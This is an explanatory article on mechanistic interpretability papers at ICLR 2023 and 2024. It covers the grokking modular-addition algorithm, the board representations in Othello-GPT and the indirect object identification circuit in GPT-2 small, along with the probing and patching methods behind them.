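# Mechanistic interpretability papers at ICLR 2023 and 2024

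## What mechanistic interpretability is and how it reached ICLR

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering the computation that its internal parts carry out. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the finished network does. Nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why the network gives one answer rather than another.

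Four papers brought this work to the 2023 and 2024 meetings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading conferences in machine learning. Each claimed to have found something different inside a network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues) described an algorithm that small networks use to add numbers. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) reported that a network trained on sequences of Othello moves represents the state of the board. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how a small language model picks the right one of two names. At the 2024 conference, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) broke a language model's internal activity down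 into a long list of features, each meant to stand for one property of the text. Later work generally cites this last paper as Cunningham et al., following the author order on the arXiv preprint, but the ICLR proceedings list Huben first.

The phrase "reverse engineering" comes from software. A company usually ships a program as compiled machine instructions that hardly anyone can read, and a reverse engineer works back from them to something like the original source code. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) credit the field's first explicit definition to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who proposed to approach transformers as a programmer might try to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". In this comparison, the weights are the compiled program. The activations,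 the numbers a network's internal parts produce while it processes a particular input, correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs.

Researchers differ in how completely they aim to recover the code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets the goal as a full specification, as explicit as pseudocode. Of the four papers, only the one by Nanda and colleagues claims to come close to this, and only for networks that perform one kind of addition.

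### The parts of a transformer

All four papers study transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. An example from Wang and colleagues is enough to introduce the parts:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Here the sensible continuation is "Mary".

The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the sentence. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues studied, has 12 layers, and each layer has two kinds of parts. Its 12 attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier positions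 it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. The layer's MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token position separately and consists of individual neurons. If *x* is the residual stream that enters a layer, then after the attention heads have done their work it is

*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*),

where each *h* is the output of one head. The MLP then adds its own output in the same way. Since everything enters by addition, a researcher can take the sum apart again and examine what a single head put in.

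The vector at the last position, the word "to", initially contains information only about that word and its position. The MLPs cannot bring in the name "Mary" from an earlier position, because they work on one position at a time. So if the model predicts "Mary", some attention head must have moved the information there, and the heads are the natural place to start looking.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "to" into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "Mary" scores 3 points higher than "John", the model makes "Mary" *e*³, or about 20, times as probable. Wang and colleagues change something inside the model and use this logit difference to measure how far the preference for "Mary" falls.

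### Reading, removing and replacing

Suppose a researcher claims that when GPT-2 small reaches the second "John", it represents the fact that this name has already occurred. One way to test the claim is with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract a chosen fact from the activations. The researcher collects thousands of sentences, some with a repeated name and some without, and records the activation vector *x* at the relevant position in each. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w*·*x* + *b* is positive when the name is a repeat and negative when it is not. This probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum; other probes are small neural networks. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about whether the name is a repeat.

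That is weaker evidence than it looks. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself from information that the model never combined. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods lacked proper experimental design and so seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Even a probe that avoids this problem establishes only a correlation between the activations and the fact. The information may be in the residual stream without any later part of the network using it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

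To find out whether the network uses something, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation, or knockout, removes a part's contribution and leaves the rest of the network to run as before. The crude version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts may depend on the average output as a kind of constant. They therefore replaced a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences, which removes what varies between those sentences but keeps what they share.

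Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical form but three unrelated names. An average over sentences that all repeat a name would still have shown that some name was repeated, so the knockout would not have removed the information being tested. Whichever average is used, ablation can also miss an important part if a second part can do the same job, because removing the first may then change very little.

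Activation patching is more precise: it replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different input. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence, then on a version in which *Mary* gave the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". A third run uses the original sentence again, but with a single head's output copied in from the second run. If the model's preference shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that head's output carries information about who gave the drink, and later parts of the model use it. This is causal evidence, which a probe can't provide, because the copied output is the only difference between the first and third runs. The result may not hold for other kinds of sentence.

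Researchers can use these tools to look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. Wang et al. test a proposed circuit by knocking out everything outside it and checking whether the circuit can still do the task. Their circuits are made of whole components, such as attention heads. In the earlier work that popularised the term, circuits were made of features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one property of the input. Cunningham et al. later returned to features as the basic unit.

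### From blog posts to a conference

People studied the inner workings of neural networks long before this field had a name. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to the 1980s, and probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Most of the researchers who worked on language models were in natural language processing (NLP) and had their own venues. These included the BlackboxNLP workshop from 2018 and, from 2020, an interpretability track at ACL, the main NLP conference.

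Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The articles dealt with image recognition, where the usual way to explain a network's decision was then to highlight the pixels that had influenced it most. Olah wanted a name for work that instead explained what the neurons compute, in terms of their weights. Researchers from that project moved to Anthropic and in 2021 started a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on language models.

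A community grew up around the two series. Many of its members came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether, and many worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 members shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against academic publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

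The grokking paper has this background. It began as a forum post, Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, published in August 2022, about five weeks before the ICLR deadline. Neel Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic and was by then doing independent research, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). He joined DeepMind soon afterwards.

### Four papers among thousands

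ICLR, which began in 2013, makes every submission and its reviews public, even when the paper is rejected. Each paper gets at least three reviews, and an area chair then weighs them in a further report. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers objected to and what the authors changed in response. This is somewhat useful for the circuit paper, whose reviewers pressed for more modest claims.

In 2023 ICLR sorted accepted papers into "notable top 5%", "notable top 25%" and posters. RIKEN AIP (2023), a Japanese research centre with papers in the programme, matched the top two tiers to what ICLR had traditionally called orals and spotlights. Figures in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, compiled from the conference's review site, show that the percentages refer to accepted papers. ICLR accepted 1,575 of 4,955 submissions (32%), with 91 in the top tier, 280 in the middle tier and 1,204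 as posters. RIKEN AIP puts the number of submissions at 4,966. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 7,304 submissions and 2,260 acceptances, of which 86 were orals, 367 spotlights and 1,807 posters.

| Paper | Institutions | Year and tier | Model studied | What it claims to have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Independent researchers; UC Berkeley | 2023, top 25% | Small transformers trained on modular addition | An algorithm |
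| Li and colleagues | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern | 2023, top 5% (oral) | A GPT variant trained on Othello moves | A representation of the board |
| Wang and colleagues | Redwood Research, UC Berkeley | 2023, poster | GPT-2 small | A circuit of 26 attention heads |
| Cunningham and colleagues | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | 2024, poster | Small open language models (Pythia) | A set of features |

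The grokking paper was in the top 25% tier; the words "oral presentation" on its ICLR page describe the talk. Only the Othello paper came entirely from universities. Redwood Research and Apollo Research are AI safety organisations, EleutherAI is an open-source research group, and MATS is a mentoring programme that Saphra and Wiegreffe single out as a main way into the field.

### Were they the first?

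Nanda, reviewing his own work a year or so later in a comment under the forum post, called the grokking paper "the joint first mech interp paper at a top ML conference". Its partner in that claim is the circuit paper, for which a reviewer on LessWrong said the same. The claim stands or falls with the definition of the field, and Saphra and Wiegreffe show that the definition is in a poor state. They distinguish four current meanings:

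- research that finds the causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output, at the level of its internal representations;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
- all research on AI interpretability.

Nanda is right, or nearly right, if the criterion is membership of the community. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves cite both papers when they describe how that community began to publish at academic conferences.

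The claim is false under either technical meaning, and some of the evidence is in the circuit paper. Where Wang and colleagues state the aim of mechanistic interpretability, they cite Geiger and colleagues, who published a causal analysis of neural networks in 2021 at NeurIPS, another of the three leading conferences. They also cite a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, who used activation patching to edit facts stored in a language model. ICLR itself had precedents, such as a 2019 paper by Anthony Bau and colleagues on how to identify and control important neurons in translation networks. The Othello paper also combined probes with interventions, and it appeared at the same conference in a higher tier.

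It is hard to see a technical principle behind the boundary in Nanda's own guide to the field. He counted activation patching as mechanistic and the paper by Meng and colleagues as not, though he credited that paper with the technique. (Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.) NLP researchers were understandably annoyed. Yonatan Belinkov complained that one much-noticed paper ignored about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The community that arrived at ICLR in 2023 had its own questions and its own taste in problems, but much of its toolkit was already in use there.

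### What publication was worth

Nanda was unsure whether peer review had been worth the trouble. He thought it made the paper's writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though he gave most of the credit to his co-author Lawrence Chan, and some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. It also made the work look more legitimate and made it easier to cite. But he guessed that less than half of the attention and new recruits the paper brought to the field came from the conference, and that going viral on Twitter, with some 300,000 views, had done more. The paper gathered over 100 citations in less than a year, though Nanda said a decent share of them merely used it as a standard reference for the field's existence. These are one author's impressions of his own paper, and his guess about the conference's effect can't be tested.

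The field clearly grew at ICLR in later years, but the growth is hard to measure. Alice Rigg skimmed the titles of about 4,000 submissions to the 2025 conference and compiled a reading list of well over 120 entries for people interested in this kind of work. The list is a personal selection from papers not yet accepted, and her search terms included "scaling law" and "oversight", so it overstates the number of strictly mechanistic papers. The conference as a whole was also growing. ICLR reported 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and 5,355 acceptances.

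## Models trained on artificial tasks: modular addition and Othello

The grokking paper and the Othello paper each study a small transformer trained from scratch on a task whose rules are fully known. One model adds two numbers, and the other chooses legal moves in Othello. Researchers can therefore check their explanations of how the model works against the rules. They can't do this for a language model, because nobody can write down the correct procedure for continuing English text. The drawback is that the results may not carry over to models trained on text.

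### Grokking

In modular addition, sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, where four hours after ten is two. Nanda and colleagues used sums that wrap around at 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130. Their main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon got every training pair right but still did very poorly on the others, which means it had memorised the answers. Training would normally stop there, but after around 10,000 epochs (passes over the training pairs), accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this delayed generalisation in 2022, called it grokking.

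These networks grokked only with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, performance on the training and test pairs improved together, without the delay seen in grokking.

### How the network adds

The network turns addition into rotation. It places each number on a circle, and the circle has a frequency *k*, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn. The number 60 then lies at 156.1° and 70 lies at 242.1°. Write *w* for 2π*k*/113. The calculation goes as follows:

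1. The embedding, which works as a lookup table, converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values to get the position of the sum: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), with a matching formula for the sine. In the example this gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) ≈ 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is one full turn more than 38.2°, and 38.2° is where 17 lies on the circle.
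3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). They need only a weighted sum for this, because the sine and cosine of *wc* are constants. The result is 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. The network repeats all this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit for each *c*.

One frequency would be enough to identify the right answer if the arithmetic were perfectly precise. But some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The wrong answers 9 and 25 are each eight steps from the right answer, 17. At frequency 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle, so 9 and 25 score 0.998 against 1 for 17. At frequency 35 they score −0.990. The main network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, 17 would score 5, while 9 and 25 would each score about 1.4 and the neighbouring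 answer 18 about −1.97.

The network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to, and training does not always produce these five frequencies. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

### How good the evidence is

Nanda and colleagues fitted the model's logits, about 1.4 million in total, with a weighted sum of the five cosines. There is one logit for every combination of two inputs and a possible answer, and the sum explained 95% of their variance. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons each closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency.

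A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one key frequency from the logits sharply increased the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the network's other computations were making its performance slightly worse.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" claims in its abstract to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition. This is a little strong, since about 15% of the neurons don't fit the paper's formula well, and Nanda has since said that he and his coauthors didn't fully understand some details of the model. The account is still much more complete than any yet given of a language model.

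### Three phases of training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for the partly formed algorithm in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its logits, so it falls as the addition algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network can fit those pairs by memorization.

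| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss both fall; the network makes no use of the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly drops |

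During the middle phase, the network shows no visible improvement for 8,000 epochs, but it is gradually replacing memorised answers with a method that works on any pair of numbers. Its performance improves suddenly only after what remains of the memorisation stops interfering.

The paper presents this as a proof of concept for understanding abrupt changes in larger models, but the approach has serious limits for that purpose. Both measures rely on frequencies that the researchers read off the finished network. A variant in a footnote avoids this by trying every frequency, but it still requires knowing that the solution will consist of frequencies. The paper also acknowledges that the measures cannot predict when grokking will occur. Advance warning of a new ability in a large model would require knowing the form of the solution beforehand and predicting when the ability will appear.

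### Other algorithms, other models

In *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason why the network switches from memorisation to a general algorithm. On their account, the general algorithm is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorisation becomes less efficient with every additional example, while the general algorithm does not. There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorisation is more efficient. To test this, they took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on much less data, and the networks went back to failing on unseen pairs. The theory helps predict whether a network will grok.

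*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) complicates the original paper's account by showing that modest changes to the architecture or training settings can produce a different algorithm for the same task. It calls the procedure described above the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates, and computes the answer from the midpoint. Some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

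In a later replication, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two plain MLPs on addition modulo 97, and all three represented numbers with a few frequencies. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the transformer's embedding and about 75% of each MLP's. This confirms that the models represent numbers as points on circles, but it doesn't show which algorithm they use, because the Clock and the Pizza both start from circles.

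Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had applied the wrong transform. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Ordering the numbers by exponent makes the frequency pattern sparse again and shows that the network is adding exponents. The network looked uninterpretable until someone guessed the right coordinates, which is far easier when the task is textbook algebra.

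Nanda himself thinks people overrate the grokking paper. In a comment on his post with Lieberum, he wrote that his techniques were very specific to modular addition and not much use on real models. He called grokking a fragile state that appears only when the settings are just right, and doubted that it is the key to how language models learn. He also wrote that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model, and he considered further work on small algorithmic tasks "largely played out".

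He did hope the algorithm would be relevant to how language models add, and in 2025 it proved to be, at least in part. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with six to eight billion parameters and found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line for overall size. They argued that the models add with a version of the Clock. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described Claude 3.5 Haiku's method differently. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another finds the exact last digit, using features that resemble entries in an addition table. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, so the two accounts overlap, but neither is as complete as the one for the toy network.

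### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the previous moves. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which a player can move. The data contained no description of the board or of which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games and another from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the synthetic version's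 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorising games can't explain the Othello model's low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

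| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did very well, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

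A nonlinear probe might compute the board state itself rather than read it from the network's activations, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the activations. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified the disc as black. They made this change at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore the original disc. Then they checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board.

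If the edited board allowed *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of these errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of 1,000 test positions, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is the most convincing in the paper because no game in the training data could have led to those boards, so the network can't have been relying on similar games.

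### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity less than a year later. The paper used the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games, but labeled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% for a linear probe on black and white.

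Relabelling discs as "mine" and "yours" works because the network predicts moves for both sides, and in those terms the rule for a legal move is the same for both. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so to recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't do that, but the original nonlinear probes could, so they were calculating colour from a linear representation.

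Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found a simpler way to edit the board. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream, with no step-by-step adjustment, and got 0.10 errors per position, about as good as the original method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

A probe can score well even if the network ignores flips, because much of an Othello board can be guessed from who played where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used this board without flips as a baseline. The linear mine/yours probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network does track flips. Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board and uses it, but wrong about the form of that representation.

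### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time for a whole game, as a human player would. Attempts in 2024 to trace its computation neuron by neuron suggested that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each cover a small part of the board.

One neuron in the second layer, for example, becomes active when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is. Hundreds of other neurons each detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. The network could still contain a compact general algorithm, but nobody has found one.

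Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about the middle of the game, the Othello network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board state. Most empty squares are legal moves by the end of the game, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board state and these clues.

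### What counts as a world model

Whether all this amounts to a "world model" depends on the definition. Three of the Othello researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later gave theirs in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). It requires that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can map the network's activations to a simplified state of the world. To rule out trivial cases, it also requires that no equally simple function can get that state from the input or the output. The world model is causal if changing the state also changes the output in the expected way. The network does not have to simulate the effects of actions, and it may also use brittle heuristics.

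*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) evaluates models only by their behaviour. By its definition, a model recovers the world if it accepts exactly the sequences that the world's rules allow. The paper tests whether a model treats sequences alike when they lead to the same state (compression) and tells them apart when they lead to different states (distinction).

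They show that checking whether single next moves are legal is a poor test of this, using a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A model that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

In one example, researchers trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But the street map implied by the models' routes contained impossible streets, and when the researchers forced detours on 1% of turns, the model trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its journeys. Probing for the current intersection doesn't test whether a model has learned how the streets connect.

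This paper's results do not refute Othello-GPT, although its abstract reports incoherence in every domain. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and 0.99 and 1.00 on the two distinction measures, where 1 is perfect, and detours hardly affected it. The model trained on championship games failed, scoring 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Some of that may be unfair to a model that learned to imitate experts, who ignore many legal moves. Its performance on detours is harder to explain this way: when random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices, it finished only 5% of games without an illegal move. The synthetic model, which is behind the best-known Othello results, therefore does well on both the probes and this paper's tests. The two methods disagree about the championship model, because a probe can read its board fairly well but it often makes illegal moves outside expert play.

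Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claim considerably stronger evidence than the earlier papers. They trained seven models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and with the full synthetic data all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, which is a solid replication of the behaviour. The evidence about internal representations is weaker. They aligned the activations of pairs of models without supervision and found similarities between 72.6% and 97.2%, but this compares the models with each other and not with the true board, and two similar networks can share the same mistakes. The models in that comparison had also seen only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time.

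Othello has since become a standard test case, including for sparse autoencoders, but how far the result extends to language models is unclear. Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about who sits where at a table. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it usually accepted some further statement after one description of the seating and rejected the same statement after an equivalent description. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the test can't show what it represented internally. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that general-purpose systems will have at most "local" world models, which guide a model's output on one kind of input but don't explain its output on other kinds.

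## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Language modelling is not defined by a fixed set of rules, as modular addition and Othello are. Wang and colleagues therefore studied one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John", the subject. A simple procedure gives the same answer by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left.

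The team generated sentences like this from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of sentences. But its mean probability was 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The circuit therefore explains how the model ranks the two names, but it doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all.

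The researchers chose this task largely because it is well defined and easy to break into steps. They called such work "streetlight interpretability" because it focuses on behaviours that are easy to study, and warned that most behaviours are probably harder to explain.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect on the output, including any effect that passes through later heads. To map a circuit, researchers need to know which heads feed directly into which. Wang and colleagues developed path patching for this purpose. It changes what one head sends to one destination:

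1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Tom and Ruth. Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but take the chosen head's output from the three-name version and hold every other head at its original output. Record what the destination would now receive. The destination can be a later head or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.
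3. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value at the destination, and let everything after it run normally. The fall in the logit difference shows how much the direct path matters.

As in the team's knockouts, the replacement comes from a three-name version because this keeps the grammar the same but repeats no name. An early version of the work mistakenly knocked heads out using averages over the task's own sentences, which made the heads that detect repetition seem to matter very little.

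### From the repeated name to the answer

The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. The model computes in the other direction, beginning at the second "John".

At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to (draw information from) the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads get the same information indirectly. Two previous token heads have already recorded, at the word "went", that the token before it was "John". When "John" appears again, the induction heads attend to "went", the token that followed it the first time. Earlier research had found that heads of this kind help a model continue repeated phrases. In this circuit, their output instead signals that "John" is a repeat and points to its first occurrence. The team did not work out how the output does this. Only two of the duplicate token heads and two of the induction heads clearly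 showed the expected attention pattern.

At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") collect this information from the second "John" and reduce the attention that later heads pay to the first "John". Their signal contains both the repeated name and its position. The researchers separated the two by patching in outputs from altered sentences, and found that position matters more. When the names were random but the positions unchanged, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the name was right but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing both gave −3.16, nearly as large as the normal difference but in the opposite direction.

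Three name mover heads complete the task by attending to names and copying them to the output. The S-inhibition signal directs most of their attention (59% on average) to "Mary". The team calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

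Later work supports this grouping of heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) swapped weights between pairs of heads in the circuit and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping two name movers changed the predictions less than swapping a name mover with a head from a different group. On a scale of group cohesion from −1 to 1, the original grouping scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28.

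### Negative and backup name movers

Two other heads attend to the names in the same way but lower the names' scores. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Callum McDougall and colleagues later studied one of these heads on ordinary text. When earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score, a behaviour they called copy suppression.

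Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, including the backup name movers, changed their behaviour and compensated. One negative name mover began to favour the correct answer. Copy suppression explains part of this compensation, since a head that lowers the logit for "Mary" lowers it less when no earlier head has raised it.

The team selected the eight heads that mattered most after the knockout and had no other role in the circuit. The cut-off at eight was arbitrary, and only four of the heads behave much like ordinary name movers. The team suggested dropout as the cause of this self-repair. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages spare capacity. It can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind researchers found similar self-repair in 2023 in a language model trained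 without it.

### Testing the circuit

The finished circuit has 26 heads. Counting each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, they make up 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the circuit. Here, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit and *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is knocked out.

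Faithfulness requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

Faithfulness does not show that a circuit includes the whole mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit, where ∖ means "without". In other words, the circuit and the model should perform about equally well when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit in the example fails this test because removing all its heads leaves nothing of *C*, while the model can still do the task with the other circuit.

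A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The circuit did well when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The team also ran a greedy search, which built up sets one head at a time to make the circuit do as badly as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what was missing.

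Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* of other heads in the circuit for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large, meaning that removing *v* changes *F* substantially once *K* has been removed. Every head passed, but the test was lenient. The researchers could choose a different *K* for each head, and the weakest heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

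"Interpretability in the Wild" compares the full circuit with a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It was less complete than the full circuit under random and class-by-class knockouts, but the greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both.

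All these figures were also measured with the MLPs intact. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these MLPs together gave a logit difference of −1.1. The circuit covers how attention heads move information about the names, and it depends on other computation that the paper does not explain.

### Repeating Mary

If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" too should cause it to make errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something to someone. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

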